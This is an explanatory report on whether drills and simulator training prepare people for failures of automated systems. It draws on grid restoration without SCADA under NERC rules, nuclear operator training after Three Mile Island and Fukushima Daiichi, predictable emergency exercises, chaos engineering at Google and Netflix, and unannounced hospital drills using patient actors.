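All eight companies said they had enough people. They would not need a crew at every substation, and some would send replacements to read the meters once a skilled crew had finished switching, so that the crew could move on. One company had a detailed plan to keep crews at certain base substations round the clock, have them inspect others on fixed routes, and visit the rest only when necessary.

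Most companies would use 12-hour shifts, with an emergency maximum of 16 hours. With 12-hour shifts, keeping one person at each of 40 substations would take 80 people a day, not counting relief or control room staff.

Those people would also need food and somewhere to sleep. Substations often have one or two cots but generally lack the food, water and toilets for a long stay, and nearby hotels may have no power. Most companies expected heavy traffic to delay their crews, and one had arranged helicopters in case roads became impassable.

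Substation batteries typically last at least eight hours, but all the companies estimated that recovery from a widespread blackout may take more than a day, even with SCADA. Some had installed generators at the substations they would need first. Elsewhere, the batteries may run out, cutting power to the equipment that sends readings to the control room. A long blackout could therefore disable much of a company's SCADA, and working by hand would then prolong the blackout.

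### What the rules require

Three NERC standards set the main training requirements. EOP-005 covers grid companies and the plants they use for a black start. NERC's *RM17-12 Reliability Standard EOP-006-3* covers reliability coordinators, and NERC's *Reliability Standard PER-005-2* covers operator training in general. The first two set these minimums:

| Who or what | Minimum |
|---|---|
| Control-room operators | Restoration training every year |
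| Field switching crews with unusual restoration tasks | Two hours of training every two calendar years |
| Crews who start black-start generators | Two hours of training every two calendar years |
| Reliability coordinators | Two restoration drills per calendar year |
| Black-start generators | One test every three calendar years |

A reliability coordinator must invite each grid company and generating company in its restoration plans to a drill, which may be a simulation, at least once every two calendar years. Those companies must take part when asked.

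None of the three standards requires anyone to practise a restart without SCADA or EMS, so a company can meet every training requirement in sessions where all the screens work. A separate standard, EOP-008, covers the loss of a control centre and includes requirements for a backup.

Some of the people needed for a manual restart may not be required to have any restoration training. The two-hour minimum for field staff applies to "field switching personnel" whose restoration tasks fall outside their normal work. A line worker sent only to read meters does no switching, so the minimum may not apply to them.

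Two hours every two years is also very little by the standards of research on retention. In the randomised CPR trial, even practice every three months left most people short of excellent. The comparison is loose, because CPR is a physical skill that allows no time to consult instructions, whereas a substation crew can follow a written procedure while talking to an operator. But the crew could still struggle if the procedure assumes knowledge they last used two years ago.

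The rules require few checks on whether people have kept their skills. PER-005 requires companies to verify at least once that control-room operators can perform each of their assigned tasks, and to check again when a task is added or changed. It requires emergency training on a simulator or similar technology only for certain organisations, broadly those responsible for the operating limits that prevent blackouts from spreading.

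Auditors can learn even less from the restoration training records. To show that it trained its control-room operators, a company needs a copy of the course material. For field crews, it also needs the dates and length of the training. An auditor can tell from these records that the company held a course, but not whether anyone who attended could restart a grid.

The equipment tests are more concrete but also have gaps. A test must show that a black-start generator can start without outside power. The generator should also energise a bus, the set of conductors that connects it to the grid, but if it can't do so during the test, the company may confirm the ability by checking the controls instead. Companies must verify the whole restoration plan every five years, but they may do this with computer simulations alone.

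### The 2016 and 2017 studies

Regulators used more than these records in two studies. For a 2016 joint review, FERC and NERC staff examined the restoration plans of nine organisations and watched several exercises. They found the plans mostly thorough and highly detailed, but were less certain what would happen if SCADA failed during a major disturbance, and recommended a separate study.

The 2016 team also warned about assumptions in plans for recovering from cyberattacks. A company might count on a supplier for replacement hardware without arranging for it in advance. It might also overlook that a common-cause failure could leave it needing several critical systems from the same supplier at once. The team thought full operational exercises gave more insight into such plans than paper drills.

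The follow-up study began in autumn 2016, after a cyberattack on Ukraine's grid had made the question more pressing. The team invited eight organisations from different regions, based on their competence and experience of events such as blackouts and hurricanes, and all eight agreed to take part. The team read their documents, visited each one and discussed five situations, ranging from losing the data from some substations to losing SCADA completely. It promised not to link any answer to a particular company, which should have made it easier to speak frankly.

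All eight companies said they could carry out their restoration plans without SCADA or EMS, though it would take longer and need more people. The study's summary presents this as a finding that they "would remain capable" of doing so. The team had some basis for its confidence because it had studied the plans closely, but it reported no test in which it measured how well a company restarted even a simulated grid.

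A company's confidence in a restart plan it hasn't rehearsed is weak evidence that the plan will work, because the company can check each part without checking whether the parts work together. It can know that its radios work, that its crews can operate a breaker and that its black-start plant will start. A manual restart needs all of these at once, possibly for days. The companies worried that mobile networks would be overloaded in a large event. Those with satellite phones worried about limited capacity and about the delay, which makes conversation harder. These problems would arise at the same time as everyone needed to make more calls because SCADA was lost.

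The sample may also make the industry look better prepared than it is, because the team had looked for competent organisations. Most of the eight had left the loss of SCADA out of their restoration exercises, so those exercises could not reveal failures in a manual restart. One did not use SCADA to carry out its restoration steps, and it regularly practised with backup communications.

By 2016, a few companies had rehearsed a black start without SCADA and found that they needed to refine their staffing plans and add security escorts for field crews. Refresher training for people who didn't normally read substation meters could include videos of the equipment. The forms for recording readings improved after staff tried using them. The emergency command structure adapted well to the scenario, and experience from past disasters helped staff organise the extra crews.

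The companies identified these improvements by running the exercises, although a planner could have thought of any of them without one. The study does not report how many companies had rehearsed, how long their simulated restarts took or how many errors they made. It therefore provides reasonable evidence that rehearsal exposes problems, but much less evidence that a company that has rehearsed would succeed.

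Another company emphasises in its drills that transmission operators are in charge during a black start. Local distribution control centres usually direct the field crews after a storm, so crews used to storm work might otherwise look to the wrong control room for orders.

### GridEx

NERC's information-sharing centre for the electricity industry has run a voluntary security exercise called GridEx every other year since 2011. Organisations across North America take part from their own sites in what the organisers call distributed play, and executives hold a separate tabletop exercise.

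GridEx VII took place over two days in November 2023. NERC's *GridEx VII Report Highlights Further Action to Enhance Grid Resilience* reports more than 15,000 participants from about 250 organisations, including gas and telecommunications companies and the US and Canadian governments. In the scenario, participants had to work out how to restore the grid after a severe cyber and physical attack.

According to Daily Energy Insider, the recommendations on coordination from the executives' tabletop included options for keeping voice and data communications working, better arrangements for operating during long disruptions to energy markets, and closer work between industry and government. The concern about communications matches the 2017 study and NATF's survey, which put voice contact first. Because it came up in a tabletop, interviews and a survey, the concern is probably widely shared, though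 none of the three measured how well the telephones would keep working.

GridEx VIII followed in November 2025. SecurityWeek reports that participation rose by nearly 50%, partly because the organisers had made it easier to join, and by 70% among small and medium-sized organisations. SANS's *GridEx VIII 2025 Training Registration Page* describes the premise as a coordinated attack by a hostile state. RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026) adds that the scenario included a sporting event, drones and military threats. The American Public Power Association reported that NERC released its lessons-learned report on 2 March 2026, with recommendations from both the distributed play and the executive tabletop.

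An exercise on this scale can reveal problems that no company could find alone, such as two organisations each expecting the other to call first. It is less suited to testing manual work. The attacks are simulated and the real grid has to keep running, so participants cannot black out a region and restart it. A company could spend both days on calls and decisions without sending anyone to read a meter.

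The results also can't show how well the average company would cope, because companies choose whether to join and the least prepared may stay away. The larger turnout in 2025 reduces this problem but does not remove it, nor does it show that organisations had become better at restoring power.

### What has changed since 2017

The 2017 study recommended that companies practise restoration without SCADA or EMS, but that advice has not become a rule. NERC's board adopted the current version of EOP-006 in February 2017, before the study was complete. *Standards Update* (Coyne, 2026) lists new and forthcoming standards as of 27 August 2026, and none of them replaces EOP-005, EOP-006 or PER-005.

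None of the three seems close to being replaced. NERC's *Reliability Standards Development Plan 2027-2029* (2026), a draft from August, lists no project to revise them. It gives priority to large computing loads, cloud technologies and AI tools. NERC is postponing PER-005's ten-year review, along with six others, while it changes how it develops standards. NERC says the standards awaiting review have raised no compliance concerns, and that industry feedback and its analysis of past events point to no deficiencies. This is only mildly reassuring for training meant for rare emergencies, because a weakness could go unnoticed for years if nobody needs the skill.

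Companies may have added such rehearsals voluntarily, but it is unclear how many now practise a restart without SCADA, because FERC and NERC do not seem to have repeated their 2017 questions.

These failures still occur. NERC's *Lessons Learned Posted* (2026), a notice from June, announced reports on a SCADA failover event (a failover is a switch from the main system to its backup) and on a loss of telecommunications that NERC attributed to poor oversight of contractors. A company that suffered both at once could lose its screens and the telephones meant to replace them.

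## Nuclear operators: simulator training for blackout and lost instruments

Nuclear operators can't practise a serious emergency on the plant itself. The fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, so a crew that cut off the cooling for practice could melt it. Real emergencies are also too rare to learn from. Plants train their crews in simulators instead, which is now standard practice worldwide, according to *Development, Use and Maintenance of Nuclear Power Plant Simulators* (2021) from the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency.

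US rules are stricter for nuclear operators than for the people who would restart a grid, because each nuclear operator must pass a practical test every year.

### From Three Mile Island to the current rules

Few plants had training simulators before 1979, and many of those simulators were too generic. Trainees worked at panels that didn't match their own, under instructors who didn't know their plant, and practised few abnormal events (Hall, Joe and colleagues, 2022, *The evolution of the Human Systems and Simulation Laboratory*).

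In March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape, while a light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed. The operators wanted to keep one tank in the cooling system from filling completely, so they shut off the emergency water pumps. About 40% of the fuel melted. INPO's *Lessons Learned from the Nuclear Accident at the Fukushima Daiichi* (2012), a report by the US nuclear industry's safety body, counts training among the contributing factors at Three Mile Island. The operators had trained on a simulator whose controls differed in important ways from the plant's.

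The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US plants and their operators, responded with a plan for better and more varied simulator training, including emergencies and teamwork. Binding rules took longer, and a notice in the Federal Register (2001) describes earlier concerns about simulator technology and the small number of simulators built for a specific plant. In 1987 the NRC required every operating test to include a simulator and a walk-through of the plant. Applicants still had to make five significant changes to the nuclear reaction or power level on the real reactor. Staff at the NRC (1999) later concluded that a sufficiently faithful simulator might replace this experience, and current rules allow it.

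The rules in force in July 2026, which eCFR's *Operators' Licenses* reproduces from the federal code, include these minimums:

| Requirement | Minimum |
|---|---|
| Operating test | Every year |
| Written examination | Once in each training cycle of up to 24 months |
| Practice of 12 listed operations and failures, including loss of coolant and loss of electrical power | Every year |
| Practice of 15 others, including failure of a nuclear instrument or an automatic control | Every two years |
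| Work on shift | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per quarter |

The NRC may instead approve a programme based on a systematic analysis of the operators' work, so not every plant has to follow the list item by item. The rules also set no minimum number of simulator hours. A 1992 survey that Hall and colleagues cite found that plants used their simulators for an average of 2,000 hours a year, or roughly 40 hours a week.

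Operators know when a test is due, but they shouldn't know the scenario, because the rules forbid anything that would compromise the test. They can still tell from the published list what kinds of failure to expect. A separate rule requires plants to keep their larger emergency exercises from becoming predictable.

Most details of simulator design come from an industry standard, ANSI/ANS-3.5, first published in 1979 and revised five times, most recently in 2018. The NRC has endorsed the 2009 edition, according to its *FAQs for New Reactor Operator Licensing*. PolicyRisk's *NRC Updates Guide for Nuclear Plant Operator Training Simulators* reports that a draft guide would endorse the 2018 edition, with public comments due by 15 May 2026.

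The federal rules describe a simulator that copies the plant's control room and lets crews use the plant's procedures. It must behave as the plant would in normal operation, disturbances and accidents, but only in those "to which the simulator has been designed to respond". Owners must keep testing the simulator and correct any differences from the plant, but it can pass all these tests and still leave out a failure that a crew could face.

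The simulator at the Grand Gulf plant in Mississippi copies the control room down to the books on the shelves and the position of the bins. WYSO's *At U.S. Nuclear Reactors, Crews Train For The Worst*, a radio report from July 2011, describes a session there. In the simulation, a pump failed, the plant lost much of its power supply and the crew shut down the reactor. Then a pipe broke and water began to escape. The crew followed procedures in loose-leaf binders and relieved the pressure so that it could pump in more water. After the shutdown, an operator called out the reactor's pressure, so at least that gauge was still working.

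### A station blackout, step by step

A station blackout is the loss of all alternating-current (AC) power at a nuclear plant, from both the grid and the emergency generators. Batteries still supply direct current to instruments and some valves. The crew has to keep the fuel under water until somebody restores AC power or connects other pumps.

A standard approximation gives the heat that the fuel still produces:

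*P* / *P*₀ ≈ 0.066 × (*t*^(−0.2) − (*t* + *T*)^(−0.2))

*P*₀ is the reactor's heat output before shutdown, *P* is its heat output *t* seconds after shutdown, and *T* is the number of seconds it ran before shutdown. An hour after shutdown, a reactor that has produced 3,000 megawatts of heat for a year still produces about 32 megawatts, enough to boil away about 44 tonnes of cold water per hour. After a day, it produces about 14 megawatts, enough to boil away about 20 tonnes per hour.

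In a boiling-water reactor, the emergency might develop like this:

1. *The power fails.* The reactor shuts down automatically, but the emergency generators don't start or soon stop. In the simulator, the crew loses its electric pumps and turns to the blackout procedure.
2. *Steam drives the cooling.* When the water level falls, a pump driven by the reactor's own steam starts. It can supply 90 to 180 cubic metres of water an hour, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Relief valves release more steam into a pool inside the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor. The crew practises controlling this in the simulator.
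3. *Staff cut the load on the batteries.* The control room chooses which equipment to switch off, and field staff may have to open breakers elsewhere in the plant. If the batteries would last 8 hours at full load, halving the load immediately stretches this to about 16. Every hour of delay in cutting the load costs an hour of battery life. Operators learn where the breakers are by walking through the plant.
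4. *The crew lowers the pressure.* US guidelines call for about 200 pounds per square inch, roughly a fifth of the normal level. This leaves enough steam for the pump and makes it quicker to switch to a low-pressure pump later. Crews can practise this step in the simulator.
5. *Instruments fail one by one.* As the batteries run down, operators lose readings such as water level and pressure, and may not know which remaining ones to trust. Instructors can blank or falsify gauges in the simulator. Staff practise finding instruments elsewhere in the plant during a walk-through.
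6. *Portable equipment takes over.* Field staff bring in pumps and generators and connect hoses and cables. The control room opens relief valves until the pressure is low enough for the pump to push water in. This also releases water as steam, so the fuel can overheat if the new supply arrives late. The simulator can reproduce the effect on the reactor, but staff have to practise the connections in the plant.

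In a walk-through, operators typically point to the equipment and describe what they would do without operating it. This can show that they know where a valve is, but not that they could turn it in the dark while wearing a respirator. Simulator training has a similar gap. If an instructor enters that field staff connected a pump after an hour, the session does not test whether they could have done so.

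### Fukushima Daiichi

Three of the six reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan were running on 11 March 2011 when a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut off the grid. The emergency generators started, but the first of several tsunamis arrived 41 minutes after the earthquake. Flooding disabled generators, switchgear and batteries in a common-cause failure. Units 1 to 5 lost AC power, and Units 1, 2 and 4 also lost DC power. The crews of Units 1 and 2 lost most of their readings at once.

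The plant's owner, TEPCO, had based its procedures on a loss of AC power lasting no more than 30 minutes, or up to eight hours with batteries. Its emergency centre relied on a computer display of the reactors' condition and had never trained without it. In drills, staff did not lose sources of information or receive inaccurate readings. Training on severe accidents took place on a computer, with a refresher every three years.

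These findings come from a nine-person team that INPO sent to Japan in April 2012, at TEPCO's request. The team interviewed staff more than a year after the accident, when their memories may have changed, but it could use TEPCO's records and analyses. INPO added that preparations at many other plants around the world had been similar.

#### The isolation condenser at Unit 1

Unit 1 had a cooling system called an isolation condenser. Steam from the reactor rises into tubes in a tank of cold water, condenses and flows back by gravity. The system needs no pump, but its valves must be open.

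The condensers had started automatically after the earthquake. Operators then switched them on and off, as their procedures required, to keep the reactor from cooling too fast. Chart recordings show the condensers were off when the power failed, but in the dark and confusion the crew wasn't sure. Operators who went to check had to turn back because of debris, poor lighting, aftershocks and a lack of radiation protection. The emergency centre reported steam coming from the exhaust, although the condensers may not have been working at the time.

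The system also had a safety feature that some staff didn't know about. Its valves were designed to close if a steam pipe broke, and losing DC power to the control circuit triggered the same signal. The blackout could therefore close the valves of the only system that could have cooled Unit 1 without pumps.

About three hours after the blackout, some of the valve lights came back on and showed "closed". An operator opened the valves and the crew saw steam, but it soon stopped. They worried that the tank was short of water and that the tubes might break and release radioactive steam, so they closed the valves again. The tank held enough water for about 10 hours. The shift supervisor had told the crew this, but still agreed to their recommendation out of concern that water might somehow be missing.

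The control room told the operations desk in the emergency centre, but the news did not reach senior managers. They thought a condenser was cooling Unit 1, so they gave priority to Unit 2. By then the fuel in Unit 1 was probably uncovered and being damaged.

The operators of Unit 1 had little chance to learn how the isolation condenser behaved. They trained mainly on a simulator of Unit 4, which had no such condenser, and used Unit 4's blackout procedures. They learned about the condenser in classrooms and on the job, but a supervisor with 25 years' experience had never seen it run. Operators at Three Mile Island, where the accident happened 32 years earlier, had also trained on a simulator that differed from their plant.

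#### Misleading signs at Unit 3

Unit 3 kept some battery power and used two steam-driven pumps in turn. When the second began to run badly, operators shut it down to protect it, following their training and procedures. They expected to open relief valves and switch to a low-pressure pump. The valves' indicator lamps were lit, but there wasn't enough DC power to open the valves. Pressure rose quickly, and the low-pressure pump couldn't push water in.

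INPO thinks operators should consider running such a pump until it fails if the reactor has no other cooling. INPO also notes that the pump may no longer have been delivering much water, so shutting it down may have made little difference. Even so, the crew gave up one method of cooling before testing the next.

The water-level readings were unreliable too. The gauges compare the water in the reactor with a separate column of water of known height, and can read too high if the water in that column boils away. TEPCO's training material did not explain this failure in detail.

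#### Improvised repairs

Staff at Fukushima used car batteries to get some instruments working again. The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety* (2014) cites this as a response that nobody had planned or practised. To release pressure from Unit 1's containment without power, staff had to write a procedure from plant drawings during the accident. High radiation then stopped them from opening the valves by hand, and they only managed to open them another way about 24 hours after the accident began.

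Other tasks were ordinary, but contractors had done them before the accident, and some of those contractors were unwilling to work near the damaged reactors. TEPCO's staff had to learn to operate fire engines and fuel tankers, and few people on site could join electrical cables. Operators stayed on duty for three days without sleep. The plant lacked information inside the control room, and it also lacked skills, tools and rested staff outside it.

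### Whether better training would have helped

Some industry officials argued in 2011 that Japanese crews might have fared better with US-style training. US plants had exact copies of their control rooms for training, while the American Nuclear Society confirms that Japan did not require them. David Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer at the watchdog group Union of Concerned Scientists, told the radio reporter at Grand Gulf that with power out for so long, training might have changed "the pathway a little bit", but the outcome would have been largely the same. Much of the work took place outside the control rooms, and several reactors were in danger at once.

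Lochbaum's doubt is strongest for Unit 1. The National Research Council estimates that without AC or DC power, operators have a few hours at most to restore cooling and monitoring. Better knowledge of the condenser might have led managers to turn to Unit 1 sooner, but some of its valves were inside the containment, where nobody could reach them. INPO considers it unclear whether the crew could have got the condenser working.

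Staff had more time at Units 2 and 3, where the steam-driven pumps ran for more than a day. Written and practised procedures for opening relief valves with portable batteries, or for connecting fire engines, could plausibly have helped there. Aftershocks, evacuations and explosions would still have slowed the work.

The same company ran the neighbouring Fukushima Daini plant, and staff there had similar preparation. But Daini kept one line to the grid, DC power and most of its control-room instruments, so staff could still see what the reactors were doing. Managers chose a clear strategy, and about 200 workers laid 9 kilometres of temporary cable and installed new pump motors. All four reactors were safely shut down and cool by 15 March. Daini's staff did far better than those at Fukushima Daiichi, but their plant also suffered much less damage, so the comparison can't show how much the instruments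 alone helped.

US crews might not have prevented the meltdowns either. The National Research Council thought that equipment and guidelines introduced after the 2001 terrorist attacks might have helped them prevent or delay damage, but called it "not at all clear" that they could have prevented it. US guidelines for severe accidents also did not anticipate a complete loss of power. In 1981, an Oak Ridge National Laboratory study of the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had already found that neither training nor procedures adequately prepared operators for a blackout that nobody managed to stop. It warned that operators would lose reliable readings once DC power failed and the fuel began to be damaged.

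The American Nuclear Society's committee on the accident wanted simulators that could roughly estimate how a reactor would behave in accidents beyond those its designers had planned for, such as how long it would take for the fuel to be uncovered. These estimates would help crews decide which reactor to save first. The committee thought it irrelevant whether the simulators copied control rooms exactly. But Unit 1 shows that an accurate copy can matter too, since its crew needed to practise with a condenser that their simulator lacked, and the simulator would also have had to reproduce the valves closing when DC power failed.

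### Changes since 2011

The main US response was FLEX, short for "diverse and flexible coping strategies". Plants keep portable pumps and generators on site, and regional centres hold more. The NRC ordered plants to have strategies for coping indefinitely without their permanent power sources, and made this a permanent rule in 2019.

Staff may have to use FLEX equipment under bad conditions. In 2014 the National Research Council noted that the plan for one plant, Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, assumed that its batteries and DC wiring would survive. At Fukushima, three reactors lost theirs almost immediately. If the fuel has begun to melt, radiation could also keep staff away from the places where they need to connect the equipment. The industry's guidance did include ways to run the steam-driven pump and read certain instruments without DC power.

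Canadian plants bought similar equipment. Their guidelines for using it are deliberately general because nobody can predict the plant's condition, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Post-Fukushima Action Implementation at Nuclear Installations* (2023). Canadian studies found the planned actions "highly feasible", which is encouraging but weaker evidence than a measured success rate in surprise drills.

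Japan strengthened staffing as well as equipment. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency describes an arrangement for sites with several reactors in which 70 to 80 responders are always present and 180 people can gather within 10 hours. If the plant can't fill a vacancy in the emergency team, it must move to a state that the remaining staff can manage, for example by shutting down a reactor. Normal operation therefore depends on having enough emergency staff, a condition that none of the North American grid standards for restoration training imposes.

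In 2014, US operators practised severe accidents with damaged fuel only in tabletop exercises, because simulators at the time could not model them. NS Energy reports that in March 2016 Japan's nuclear regulator installed a simulator in Tokyo that models disaster conditions for both main reactor types. A general simulator like this can teach how accidents develop, but not where the valves are at a particular plant.

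The National Research Council also recommended training with missing, conflicting and misleading data. It wanted operators to practise recognising failed instruments, finding other ways to get a reading and working out what automatic systems would do as AC and DC power failed in different orders. Such training would address the mistakes at Units 1 and 3 far better than drills in which every gauge works.

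The US licensing rules only partly require such practice. Crews must practise a loss of electrical power every year and the failure of a nuclear instrument every two years. The rules don't specify how much power the crew must lose or require the two failures to happen together. A plant could therefore meet these requirements without ever training a crew for a blackout in which the gauges go dark or give false readings. Many plants may do more than the minimum.

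In March 2026 the NRC published a separate set of rules for new reactors, which also requires owners to test their simulators and correct faults. In July it proposed a broad revision of reactor licensing and safety oversight. NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* does not list the part of the code on operators' licences, so the annual test and the list of events seem to be outside the proposal's direct scope, but the proposal does cover the part that contains the FLEX rule. The final version is due in February 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

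### What success in a simulator can predict

Nuclear operators practise more often than most of the pilots, sailors and grid crews in the earlier examples practise their manual skills, and they do so in front of examiners. A crew that regularly passes realistic tests will probably handle similar failures well in the plant. But a pass predicts much less about how the crew would handle a failure that the simulator can't produce or the instructors never choose.

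Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of real emergencies resemble something in the simulator, and that crews handle 95% of those but only 30% of the rest. They would succeed in 82% of all emergencies, and the unfamiliar 20% would account for 78% of their failures. If more of the same training raised success in familiar emergencies from 95% to 99%, overall success would rise to only 85%. Raising success in unfamiliar ones from 30% to 50% would bring it to 86%.

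Crews with a high pass rate can therefore still have serious weaknesses. As crews get better at familiar emergencies, a growing share of the remaining accidents will be ones they have never practised. Nobody knows the true figures for a nuclear plant, and the success rate for unfamiliar failures is the hardest to estimate.

The flight experiment on varied practice suggests that nuclear instructors could improve simulator training by varying which instruments fail, in what order, and whether they go blank or give a believable false reading. As with the pilots, this would probably help most with problems that involve the same systems as the training, such as working out whether water is reaching the reactor.

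To find out, researchers would need to test crews on failures they hadn't practised. They can't easily do this on a plant's own simulator, which is usually busy and hard to reconfigure. Hall and colleagues describe research simulators built for such work, including one that has operated at Halden in Norway since 1983 and one that Idaho National Laboratory began building in 2010. Researchers have tested professional operators in both, but in 2022 severe-accident management was still only a possible future topic for the Idaho simulator.

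Nearly all the pilots in Casner's aviation study identified the false airspeed readings but still flew towards a stall. A nuclear experiment should therefore record whether the crew keeps the fuel cool, as well as whether it spots the faulty gauge.

Such an experiment would also need many crews. If training with false readings raised the success rate from 50% to 80%, researchers would need about 39 crews in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With four or five members per crew, that means hundreds of licensed operators. A smaller study could still show how crews go wrong, but it could easily miss a real benefit.

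## Field evidence on announced, scripted and no-notice drills

A drill for a whole organisation can test whether enough people are on duty, whether the spare equipment works and whether anyone knows whom to phone, but only if the organisation is in its everyday condition. Announcing the drill gives managers time to change that condition beforehand.

### How preparation flatters the result

Suppose an ambulance control room plans to switch off its dispatch software next Tuesday and work on paper. Managers put extra staff on the shift, and someone charges the handheld radios and refills the box of forms. The switch-off happens at ten in the morning, when calls are few, and technicians stand by to turn the software back on. These precautions protect patients, but each also removes from the drill a problem that could arise in a real failure.

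Suppose, as an invented example, that staffing, equipment and workload are each good enough on 80% of ordinary shifts, independently of one another, and that working on paper requires all three. Working on paper would then succeed on about 51% of ordinary shifts. It succeeds nearly every time in the drill because managers have secured all three beforehand. Repeating the drill doesn't correct this overestimate, because managers prepare each time.

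Keeping the main system ready also changes how people behave. Staff who know the software will return at noon can put off awkward tasks until then, whereas in a real failure nobody knows when it will return.

Announced drills still teach people the procedure and prompt them to charge the radios. They become a problem when managers treat a good result as a measure of how the organisation would cope with an unexpected failure.

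### What the NRC found in nuclear exercises

US nuclear plants hold a large emergency exercise every two years. NRC inspectors watch the plant's staff, while FEMA evaluates state and local authorities. Over time, plant owners learned what the evaluators wanted to see and wrote scenarios that displayed it. The NRC's *Enhancements to Emergency Preparedness Regulations* (2011) concluded that these scenarios had become predictable and "may precondition responders". Almost all of them had the same four features:

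- Responders could not stop the accident before radioactive material escaped.
- The plant moved through the four emergency levels in order.
- The release began only after the plant had declared a general emergency, the highest level.
- The release ended before the exercise did.

People who train this way could learn that early repairs are pointless, that they will have time to think at each level and that the public will always have to leave. Some had already learned the last lesson. The NRC (2012) described staff and officials so used to evacuation scenarios that they made decisions long before the available information could support them. In a real event, an unnecessary evacuation could kill people on the roads.

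The 2011 rule also reports that between 2000 and 2009, plants declared an emergency too late or not at all in 13 real events, although their drill scores for the same task stayed high. This is weaker evidence of conditioning than it seems, because the NRC thought the lack of a firm deadline might explain the delays, and it didn't say how many declarations plants had made on time. None of the 13 events required measures to protect the public, but the drill scores alone would not have revealed the problem.

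The NRC rejected a voluntary fix because it could not force plants to follow one. The current rule requires scenarios that don't lead participants to anticipate what comes next (text from CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal regulations, which last checked it in August 2026). Within each eight-year cycle, exercises must include an attack on the site, an accident with little or no radioactive release, and an emergency that starts at or quickly escalates to one of the two highest emergency levels. They must also cover the plant's strategies for coping with large fires and explosions, and the use of outside help.

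A plant that holds one exercise every two years has only four exercises in each cycle to cover these five elements, so it has to combine some of them. The exercises are far more varied than under the old pattern, but staff who keep count could still guess part of what is coming. For example, if the first three exercises in a cycle all ended in a large release, the fourth can't. The requirement also covers only what happens in an exercise, not when it starts.

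The NRC does not seem to have published a comparison of how responders behaved before and after the change. It could probably make one, since plants must keep records of their scenarios and many finished their first cycle years ago. The rule is good evidence that predictable exercises worried an experienced regulator, but without that comparison it does little to show that varied exercises solved the problem.

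The requirement may soon apply to fewer plants. The NRC's July 2026 proposal would let large reactors follow performance-based emergency rules instead of the rules that contain the five elements. It would also stop requiring plants to have their emergency programmes reviewed by people outside those programmes, because the NRC considers these reviews redundant given its own oversight.

Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that the commissioners have decided the NRC will stop leading mock attacks on nuclear plants by 2028. Plant owners will then run these drills, with NRC staff observing one. Owners who run their own test have more room to choose convenient conditions, even when an inspector is watching.

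### Breaking live computer systems on purpose

Software companies, unlike nuclear plants, can break the real system and repair it within minutes. Google's reliability engineers began doing this in 2006 through Disaster Recovery Testing, or DiRT, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. In *Weathering the Unexpected*, Kripa Krishnan, who led the programme, describes an annual company-wide event that lasts several days. The testers break live systems. They also stop key experts and managers from helping, to find out whether everyone else can cope. Business Insider describes a team of ten who invent scenarios such as earthquakes and Martian invasions and attack their internal targets without warning.

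Netflix automated the idea. Its engineers wrote Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down randomly chosen servers in the live service. They ran it during working hours, so that somebody was there to fix whatever broke. The practice, now called chaos engineering, usually follows four steps:

1. *State a hypothesis.* Engineers pick a measure of normal service, such as how many films customers start each second, and predict that it will hold steady when a certain server fails.
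2. *Limit the scope.* They expose a small share of users to the failure and compare them with a similar group whom they leave alone.
3. *Set an abort rule.* They decide beforehand which reading ends the test, and keep a quick way to undo the failure.
4. *Review the result.* They record what happened, fix the weakness and run the test again.

Limiting a test's scope and duration greatly reduces the number of requests lost. Suppose a test affects 1% of users, half of their requests fail, and engineers abort after two minutes. At steady traffic, the company loses as many requests as it would in a total outage of 0.6 seconds. If the same fault hit every user for an hour, the loss would equal a total outage of 30 minutes.

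Google's testers added their own rules, according to *Failure Is Not an Option* (2015), a blogger's notes from a workshop. Real emergencies take priority over simulated ones, staff label messages about the test clearly, and outside users must not notice anything. In the notes, success means finding a weakness, and testers should suspect the design of any test in which everything goes well. This is a healthier incentive than a nuclear plant's, which is to get a high score.

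The tests do find faults. Network Computing describes a simulated earthquake near Google's headquarters that took down a data centre and showed that some internal systems had no adequate backup. Some engineers had arranged for their systems to switch over to office workstations. Each of these backups might well have passed a test on its own, but nobody could reach the workstations because the "earthquake" had also disabled the login system.

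When part of Amazon's cloud service failed in September 2015, Netflix moved its traffic to other regions and reported only a brief disruption. It credited this to having rehearsed the loss of a whole region. That is the company's own account, and nobody can say how it would have fared without the rehearsals.

Most of this evidence concerns switching to a second machine rather than manual reversion. In Netflix's ideal result, no person has to do anything. Google's tests come closer to testing fallback capacity, because they remove people as well as computers. The method also depends on quick recovery. A customer whose film fails to start can press play again, but a grid operator who blacks out 1% of homes for a test leaves people without heating and may not be able to restore power on schedule.

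### Actors in the waiting room

Hospitals can use actors to run drills, whereas turning away some real patients as an experiment would be unsafe. In *Unannounced Drills Using Patient Actors to Evaluate Health Care Facility Readiness*, Kyaw, Foote and colleagues (2026) report 73 such drills in New York, New Jersey and the US Virgin Islands. Actors went to emergency departments, outpatient clinics and urgent care centres with a cough and pink eye, and reported a fever. If asked, they said they had tried to rescue a dying duck in Central Park. Staff were supposed to suspect bird flu, give the actor a mask and move them to a separate room.

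They did both in 44 drills, or 60%. When staff did act, their median times were each one minute over target, at 2 minutes to a mask and 11 minutes to a room. The clinician wore all the recommended protective equipment in only 17 of the 68 drills that reached a clinician.

The questions staff asked are more revealing than their speed. Staff asked about travel in 58 drills, but at triage they asked about sick birds or other animals in only seven. Travel questions suit diseases brought in by travellers, but the infection in this scenario came from a city park. Actors told the clinician about the duck even if nobody asked, yet staff identified the risk of bird flu in only 45 of 71 drills.

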